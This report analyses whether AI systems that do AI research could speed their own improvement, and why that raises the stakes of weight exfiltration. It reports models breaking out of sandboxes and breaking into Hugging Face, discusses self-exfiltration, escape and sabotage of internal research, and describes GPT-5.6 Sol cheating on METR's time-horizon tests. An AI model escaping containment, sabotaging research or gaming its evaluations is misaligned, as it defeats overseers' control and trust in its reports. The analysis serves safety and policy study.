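# Autonomous AI research as a threshold for containment, and why it raises the stakes of exfiltration

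## Automated AI research, containment and exfiltration: the basic ideas

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, including coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. Containment is the set of technical and organisational barriers that keep a model within the systems and permissions its developer has set. A trained model is a file that a thief might copy, or that a capable enough model might one day copy itself. If the model is good at AI research, whoever holds the copy may be able to use it to build a better one, so several AI companies treat research ability as a point at which a model needs stronger protection. How much difference this ability makes is disputed, largely because research also requires chips, which copying the file does not provide.

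### Weights, compute and agents

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and can last for months. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so using it doesn't require the training data or the original data centre.

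Compute means the chips and running time used to train a model, run it, and carry out experiments. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Many copies of the same model file can also run in parallel, which is how one model answers millions of users and how a company could set thousands of copies to work on research.

Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. They can also alter it with a further, shorter round of training (fine-tuning), for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall a copy on someone else's computers. Developers also guard their algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let them train or run better models with the same compute. These can leak separately from the weights, since a departing employee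 can remember a training method.

By itself, a model only turns text into text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program that passes its output to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back in. The model and the program together are called an agent. An agent's commands normally run inside a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, and the sandbox is normally on a different machine from the one that holds the model's weights.

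### From coding assistant to closed loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will learn mathematics faster if it sees easy problems before hard ones. She writes code to reorder the training data, trains two small models, one on each ordering, and compares their scores, checking that the gap isn't noise. She then decides whether to test the idea on a bigger model, try a variant, or drop it. Chips are scarce even at the richest companies, so every experiment displaces another, and much of a good researcher's value lies in making this decision well.

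*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It cites a small study of AI researchers and engineers that sorts their work into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The report assigns the first two mainly to research scientists, who also decide how to allocate compute. Running and analysing experiments is closer to the work of research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and look for bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were most useful for engineering work.

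The report uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI development, including full automation. This broad definition is reasonable for a workshop whose participants disagreed about how far and how fast automation would go, but it groups together situations that are very different for containment.

At the low end, AI is a tool that speeds up human researchers. A person picks the question, delegates part of the work and reads the result. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. Some observers consider such tools comparable to modern programming languages or the spreadsheet.

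When an AI system does whole projects under direction, a person sets the goal and budget and judges the result, and the system does everything in between, perhaps for days. To do this, it needs standing access to code, data and chips, and nobody watches each step.

In a closed loop, AI systems also choose the research questions, train the next model and hand the work over to it. This is the full form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. A weak version exists as soon as a coding assistant helps to train its successor, so experts disagree about how strong the loop will get and whether people will remain a necessary part of it.

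A company could move gradually from directed projects to something close to a closed loop without ever deciding to. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Developers also use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce, and that competition leaves them less time to try. Much of this AI use happens out of public view because companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment.

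### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to company policy

The closed loop is an old idea. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, considered a machine better than any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that, in the line Toner and colleagues quote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

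Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The conclusion follows only if the gains in ability from one round keep pace with the growing difficulty of the next, and his argument doesn't establish that. But to start the loop, a machine would only have to beat people at AI research, not at everything, as Good assumed. Companies began to track that narrower ability six decades later.

They did so in frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts that OpenAI's 2023 version already described a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". The fear was a burst of progress too fast for anyone to anticipate or react to. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says stronger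 safeguards or a new risk assessment are needed.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first frontier AI safety policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. Automated AI research was among the three most common concerns in these policies, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Still, only six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) listed AI research or self-improvement by name among the threats they covered, while eleven had commitments on keeping model weights secure.

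### Breaking in, breaking out, escape, infiltration and theft

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems, and newspapers took up the phrase "rogue AI", which covered too many kinds of event. Sourbut's October essay, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut writes that the first two have already happened and the other two are hypothetical, though perhaps near.

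Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers, by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do every day. An AI agent can do this without overcoming any barrier around itself. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* describes a hacking exercise, run by an outside firm called Irregular, in which Anthropic's models attacked the systems of three real companies. The article speaks of an escape, but the models didn't have to break out of the sandbox, because it still had a connection to the internet.

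In a breakout, strictly defined, a model gets past the barriers of its own environment and reaches systems outside it, while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The standard example is from July 2026, when, Scientific American reported, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

Full escape would leave a model running where its developer can't switch it off. For example, a model might copy its weights to rented servers and pay for them with money it earns online. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes a demanding version from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, whose "self-sovereign" agent earns revenue, holds the funds under its own keys, buys its own compute, and replicates to persist. The July agents did none of these things. They took computing power that nobody had given them, but somebody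 else was paying for every machine they used. An escaped copy might also run for a while on hijacked machines, so the four conditions describe a durable escape better than a brief one.

A model could infiltrate the company that built it without escaping, by using its legitimate access for ends its developer never set. Transformer's article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of a model that sabotages the code researchers run experiments with, fudging a few numbers or steering them towards dead ends. If the experiments concern the next model, the damage could carry over into it.

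Sourbut's types all concern what an AI system does, but theft by people may have the same result. Outside hackers or an employee could copy the weights, and Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious insider could use an otherwise well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government. Specialists often rate a developer's protection against theft on a scale from the American research institute RAND, which runs from security level 1 (SL1), enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the best-resourced states.

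American agencies make a similar distinction between people and machines. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices on "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. All of Sourbut's types could fall under that description, but theft by people doesn't.

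The main question about any event involving a model that can do AI research is whether the model's weights are exfiltrated, meaning copied to computers its developer does not control. When the model does the copying, this is called self-exfiltration, the subject of a 2023 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

| Event | Do the weights move? | Can the developer still shut the model down? |
|---|---|---|
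| Breaking in | No, unless the target is the store of weights itself | Yes |
| Breaking out | No | Yes, once staff notice |
| Full escape | Yes, by self-exfiltration | No |
| Infiltration from inside | Not necessarily, though it could prepare the way | Yes, if staff notice and still control the machines |
| Theft by people | Yes | Only the original, not the stolen copy |

The "no" beside breaking out depends on how the developer lays out its computers. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *but have the weights left the server*, one participant took a conference talk on the Hugging Face attack to mean that the model had gained full administrator rights on the machine where it was running. If that machine had held the weights, copying them out would have taken little more work. The counterargument is that a developer will almost surely put the different jobs of running an agent on separate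 computers, so the machine an agent controls after taking over its sandbox would have no weights on it. This is a reason to think that the weights stayed put, but not evidence that they did. The argument is also weaker if the agent can move between machines, as participants in the discussion understood this one to have done.

One case falls between the rows of the table. Someone, or the model itself, might start an unauthorised copy on the developer's own chips, inside its data centre, without any of the usual monitoring. The developer would then have lost control of the weights even though they were still in the building. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", which covers both this case and copies that run elsewhere. A misaligned AI that does research might even be better off running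 inside the data centre, because the chips are there.

### Two factors: chance and harm

All of this fits a simple frame:

expected harm = (chance that a copy leaves control) × (harm if it does)

"Leaves control" here includes the unauthorised copy in the data centre. The formula does not cover sabotage by a model that still runs under its normal safeguards, which needs separate treatment. The harm should include only what the loss of control adds. If equally capable models are already free to download, losing one more copy adds little.

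Tying security to a capability threshold is meant to keep expected harm from rising as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates a 1 in 100 chance of losing control of a model, and that its next model would do ten times as much harm in the wrong hands. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer has to reduce the chance of losing control of the next model to 1 in 1,000.

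Research ability may raise both the chance of exfiltration and the harm it would cause. The harm may be greater because the holder of a copy could use it to make a better model, or because an escaped copy could try to do so itself. The chance may be greater because a model that does research needs access to code, chips and experiments that a chatbot never gets, and because such a model is more valuable to steal. If the chance doubles and the harm triples, expected harm goes up sixfold. If a shortage of compute keeps a lost copy from improving much, the harm barely increases, and the case for extra containment has to rest on the greater chance of exfiltration.

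The chance of exfiltration and the harm it would cause both depend on who ends up with the copy, so the expected harm should be calculated separately for each route and then added up. A well-resourced state is more likely than a criminal gang to succeed in stealing the weights, and it is also more likely to own the chips needed to put an AI researcher to use. Multiplying an average chance by an average harm ignores this correlation and underestimates the expected harm.

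## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement

New chips take a long time to arrive because someone has to build the factories and data centres first. Software, which in this debate means everything about an AI system except the hardware, can change much faster. It includes the design of the network, the training method, the training data and the program wrapped around the finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, therefore examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same.

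Suppose a company has a model that can do everything its researchers do, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. The copies discover how to get the same performance from half the computation. The company can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or use the saving to train a more capable model. Either way, it has a stronger research workforce to find the next improvement. But the workforce has already found the easy improvements, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and otherwise slows down.

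If AI systems did AI research, the workforce could be very large from the start. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and eighteen others published a paper on automating AI research. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. Dong (董), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that this estimate assumes an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's frontier models. If it cost a hundred times as much, automation would add the equivalent of only tens of thousands.

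A sudden increase in the number of researchers gives a one-off jump in the speed of progress, but progress won't necessarily keep getting faster after that.

### The growth model

To separate the jump from what comes after it, most researchers borrow a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, it reads:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

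A is the level of the software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double the pace. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually lower. At 0.8, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 74%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. At 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the progress from the same effort by 29%.

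When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI systems do it on a fixed number of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, growth accelerates as the software improves. If it is below 1, growth slows, and if it is exactly 1, the software improves at a steady exponential rate.

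The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord derives the same result. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the formula describes a growing quantity of AI labour and leaves out any growth in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. (Readers who compare papers should watch the letter r. Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β and Ord for 1 + λ − β. Both versions cross 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else.)

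Two worked cases show how much λ matters. In both, the first doubling of A takes six months and β is 0.5. Under the formula, each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.07 times |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 7.9 months |
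| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 11.2 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 28 months | 84 months |

With λ at 0.4, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit. With λ at 0.8, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.81), or about 32 months. Taken literally, this result means the software would become infinitely good in month 32.

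A reaches infinity because the equation sets no upper limit on it, holds λ and β constant, and feeds every improvement back into research immediately, so the result is not a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before then, much as a population that grows exponentially eventually runs out of food. But that could happen late in the process. If software could improve at most a thousandfold, the formula could still describe most of that improvement, which would be complete within 28 months.

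The six-month length of the first doubling matters as much as λ. If a huge AI workforce cut it to one month, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of six. The slowing case would then reach ten doublings in 14 months, so AI can improve too fast for people to oversee even if its progress never accelerates.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Past research offers a way to estimate λ/β. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must just offset growth in difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, the ratio is 1.

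Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles roughly every six months. One analysis they use found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. An informal analysis found that the amount of text a model of given quality can process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson then compare software growth with growth in the number of researchers and conclude that software has probably grown faster, which would put λ/β above 1.

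The September 2026 paper relies on similar evidence. Dong reports that its central estimates of returns, from the history of three areas of AI research, run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If companies fully automated AI research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster in about 18 months. In the accelerating case in the table, where λ/β is 1.6, the same speed-up takes about 29 months.

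These estimates are weak evidence for what AI systems would achieve as researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found that the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all had wide uncertainty ranges that included values above and below 1. Much of the trouble is that research effort is hard to measure. For example, a count of papers published in one field misses ideas that came from other fields or moved from universities into companies.

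The speed of software progress is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold efficiency gain per year, for small models, to a tenfold gain. If research effort triples every year, those estimates put λ/β between about 0.4 and 2.1.

It is also hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies are growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. If a calculation counts only researchers, it attributes to them progress that the extra chips may have made possible. The historical data also describe thousands of people with different training and habits, whereas millions of copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

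### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Sceptics of a fast loop mainly point to the limited supply of chips for experiments. If a company has enough chips to run a hundred experiments a month, adding a thousand AI researchers would produce many more ideas, but the company could still run only a hundred experiments. Companies do treat experiments as important. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments.

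The growth model can include this limit by making effort, E, depend equally on the number of researchers and the amount of experimentation, as the square root of their product. If experimentation is fixed, doubling the researchers raises E by only 41%. A λ of 0.8 then has the same effect as a λ of 0.4, and the accelerating case becomes the slowing one. If adding researchers without adding experiments had no effect, E would stay flat and each doubling would take 41% longer than the last.

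Eth and Davidson reply that experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. This has historically been true of both experiments and final training runs. If the compute needed for an experiment halves every time A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and λ returns to its full value of 0.8. Better researchers might also lose fewer runs to bugs and choose more informative tests, though how much compute this would save is a guess.

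Whether the reply works depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, each test takes less compute as software improves. If they need a model close in size to the company's largest, each test takes up a fixed share of the chips, and better software doesn't let them run more tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that points towards the second possibility, by Gundlach and others, who estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the most valuable ideas may therefore be hard to recognise in a small test.

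Nobody has measured how well researchers can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. The group suggests that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

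OpenAI's use of its research compute is some evidence that AI labour can substitute for experiments. The company reported that the share spent on running AI models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Those chips could have run experiments, so OpenAI presumably thinks the AI labour is worth more than the experiments it displaces. However, this shows only that some substitution is worthwhile at the current share, which may still be small.

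Assuming a fixed number of chips is also unrealistic for a large company. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an additional, slower loop that depends on construction and politics. Local opposition, for example, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An outsider with a stolen copy of the model and few chips would reach the limit on experiments much sooner than the company.

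### Training time and human review

Each round of self-improvement takes time, even with unlimited chips, because a discovery must be built into a new model before that model can make further discoveries. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether the runaway improvement in the formula is possible.

He illustrates this with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, because they run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, with the number of doublings reaching infinity after four years. The scenario works only because the rounds shrink towards zero. If no round can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an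 infinite one. Their combined effect could still be enormous, because each round might bring a bigger gain than the last.

The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. An AI system can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, while a better main training run takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes a good researcher. He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate as machines replace people, settle into a steady but much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

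Training time makes the accelerating case in the table harder to sustain, because the tenth doubling there takes less than a month and training a frontier model can take several months. Eth and Davidson answer that training runs should get shorter too, since more efficient software needs less computation to reach the same level. But a company can use a doubling of efficiency either to train an equally good model in half the time or to train a better model in the same time, and a fast loop needs both shorter rounds and better models. Changes that don't require full retraining, such as fine-tuning or a better wrapper, ease this constraint for as long as they keep yielding gains.

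Human review adds a delay that more computing power can't remove. Suppose a round of improvement takes five months of machine work, plus one month for people to check the results and approve the next model. If the machine work becomes ten times faster, the round shrinks from six months to one and a half, so it is only four times faster overall. Review then takes up two-thirds of the round, which gives a company that wants to go faster a strong reason to shorten the review.

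Review also affects how much of the AI researchers' work ends up in the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds both effects into one model. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. His reproduction number for AI research is:

R = χ × a / σ

In the ratio R = aχ/σ, a is the amount by which a gain in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the gain were lost. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small advantage grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With a at 3 and σ at 2, R would be 1.5 if the whole gain survived, but 0.75 if only half did. χ can fall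 when AI systems produce results faster than people or secure test machines can handle them.

The length of the cycle limits how fast an advantage can grow. In Burtsev's equations, an advantage grows by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research the company does in that cycle. If R is 1.5 and there are two cycles a year, the advantage can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

Burtsev runs the model with several strengths of feedback and a half-year delay. He labels one level of ability human-level AI and a higher one superintelligence. Moving from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak for R to reach 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose these strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and no direct measurements of them exist, so the years are not useful as predictions. The runs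 do show that the same starting ability can lead to very different futures. In the runs where R rises above 1, it later falls below 1 again, because Burtsev assumes that a given approach to AI has a limited stock of improvements. A major scientific breakthrough could add to that stock and start another burst.

The model also covers companies that learn from one another. If two companies' own loops each have an R of 0.7, neither could sustain growth alone. But if each also picks up improvements from the other at a strength of 0.4, their combined reproduction number is 1.1 and both accelerate. Improvements spread between companies through published research and staff who change jobs, and would also spread through stolen methods.

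### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. They distinguish this from full automation, because a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down, and progress could in principle sustain itself while people were still involved in the research.

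Their test is whether the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is the return to research, equivalent to λ/β, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better software raises a model's ability. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score, and find that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The third is how much each point of ability adds to research productivity, which nobody has measured well. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the product to exceed 1.

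Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the productivity gain per point from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

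The margin is less safe than it looks, because an average over 16 points hides any recent change, and AI appears to be getting more useful in research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the assumed return to research. If that return were 1.9, the top of the range in the September 2026 paper, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate, although the two percentages measure research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but they don't rule out that it could be soon.

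They also think that an acceleration might be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Some of these tasks have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of its chips' theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. Other tasks are only part of a larger job. If AI eliminated half of the cost of training a model but couldn't reduce the other half, the total could fall no further. The acceleration would then end unless AI also learned to improve the remaining parts. But self-improvement needs only the abilities used in AI research, so a system could improve itself quickly while still being mediocre at much else.

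### Signs that the loop is speeding up

Rapid progress isn't a reliable sign of a self-sustaining loop, because it can come from more chips and more staff. Burtsev shows that just after R passes 1, the acceleration is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress, so a company might pass that threshold without anyone noticing. The useful evidence would be whether each gain in research ability is producing a larger gain in the next cycle.

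The companies hold most of that evidence. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how quickly efficiency is improving, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

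Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, who signed in a personal capacity, want governments to make some of this reporting compulsory. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on their paper, lists the proposed indicators, including the share of research that is automated and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The researchers also propose auditors inside the companies, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, isolated environments for research, and the power to stop dangerous experiments. They accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating the last parts of research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. But they argue for acting now because an explosion might leave governments only months to respond.

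Outsiders can't yet supply values for even the basic terms of the growth model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

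## How much AI research models can do in 2026

How close a company is to a closed loop depends on how much of the research its models already do. This is hard to measure because the research tasks that are easiest to score are also the ones AI does best. The companies can watch their models do real work, but they decide what to count and how much to publish. In the summer and autumn of 2026, outsiders began to check both the task scores and the companies' own evidence. They found that AI handled the engineering side of research very well and probably made its developers faster, but failed when it had to run an original project alone.

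### Tasks with an automatic score

The early tests measured how well models could do set research engineering tasks. In METR's RE-Bench, agents and human experts attempt seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, agents rebuild the experiments in published papers from scratch. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, according to Anthropic. Fifteen months later they had saturated the test, scoring too close to the maximum for it to be of much further use.

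Newer tests require an agent to improve a model or method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to train small language models further so that they answer questions better. In MLS-Bench, the agent must devise better machine-learning methods, and a program compares the results with those of human experts. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a model about as capable as GPT-2, and reported that the agents beat the human baseline.

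Anthropic runs a similar test in which its models have to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is a large gain in skill, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the code started at less than 2% of the speed it could have reached, and Anthropic's own training code is unlikely to be that inefficient.

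All of these tests use a numerical score that a program can compute, so someone has already decided what counts as an improvement. This suits AI agents, which can try one variant after another and keep whatever raises the score. The tests don't measure how well an agent chooses a research question or decides what evidence would answer it.

Some developers have tried to test the whole research process by submitting AI-written papers to academic conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But peer review is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

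### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore fails at half of four-hour tasks, so four hours is not a safe length of time to leave it unsupervised.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the best models. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take that long, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot.

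Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had run in the same agent program. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

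| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When Sol exploited a flaw in the test, counting the attempt as a failure is too harsh if Sol could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives Sol full marks for finding the flaw. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

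METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon had little to do with it. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

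### What the companies count

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The company backed the claim with figures on how its research staff use coding agents. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much the agents run, but not how useful their work is.

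OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the published rates probably reflect well-defined research tasks more than open-ended ones.

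Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The category includes work that Claude does under human supervision, so "leads" overstates its independence. Anthropic also used its own models as raters, and a model may overlook weaknesses that it shares with the model it is rating. According to gentic.news, Anthropic separately reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest open-ended tasks in May.

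Google DeepMind has made the broadest claim and given the fewest numbers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory in August, credited recursive self-improvement with faster development and better performance in the Gemini 4 models, in a Financial Times interview at the end of November covered by Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), AI agents handle parts of the research process, where they test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. They directly control some of the compute set aside for Gemini, and Google plans to increase that share. The development of the next Gemini is not fully automated.

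Kavukcuoglu didn't explain the methods or say how much of the improvement came from them. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he also credited investments and bets that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and that Google designs its own chips. The gain is known for one older example, from 2025, when AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, made a key component of Gemini 23% faster. That is useful, but it is the kind of improvement a program can easily check.

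### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over a whole research project. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. Authors from each original team, who had spent months on the same problem, graded the results. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that works with spreadsheet-like tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

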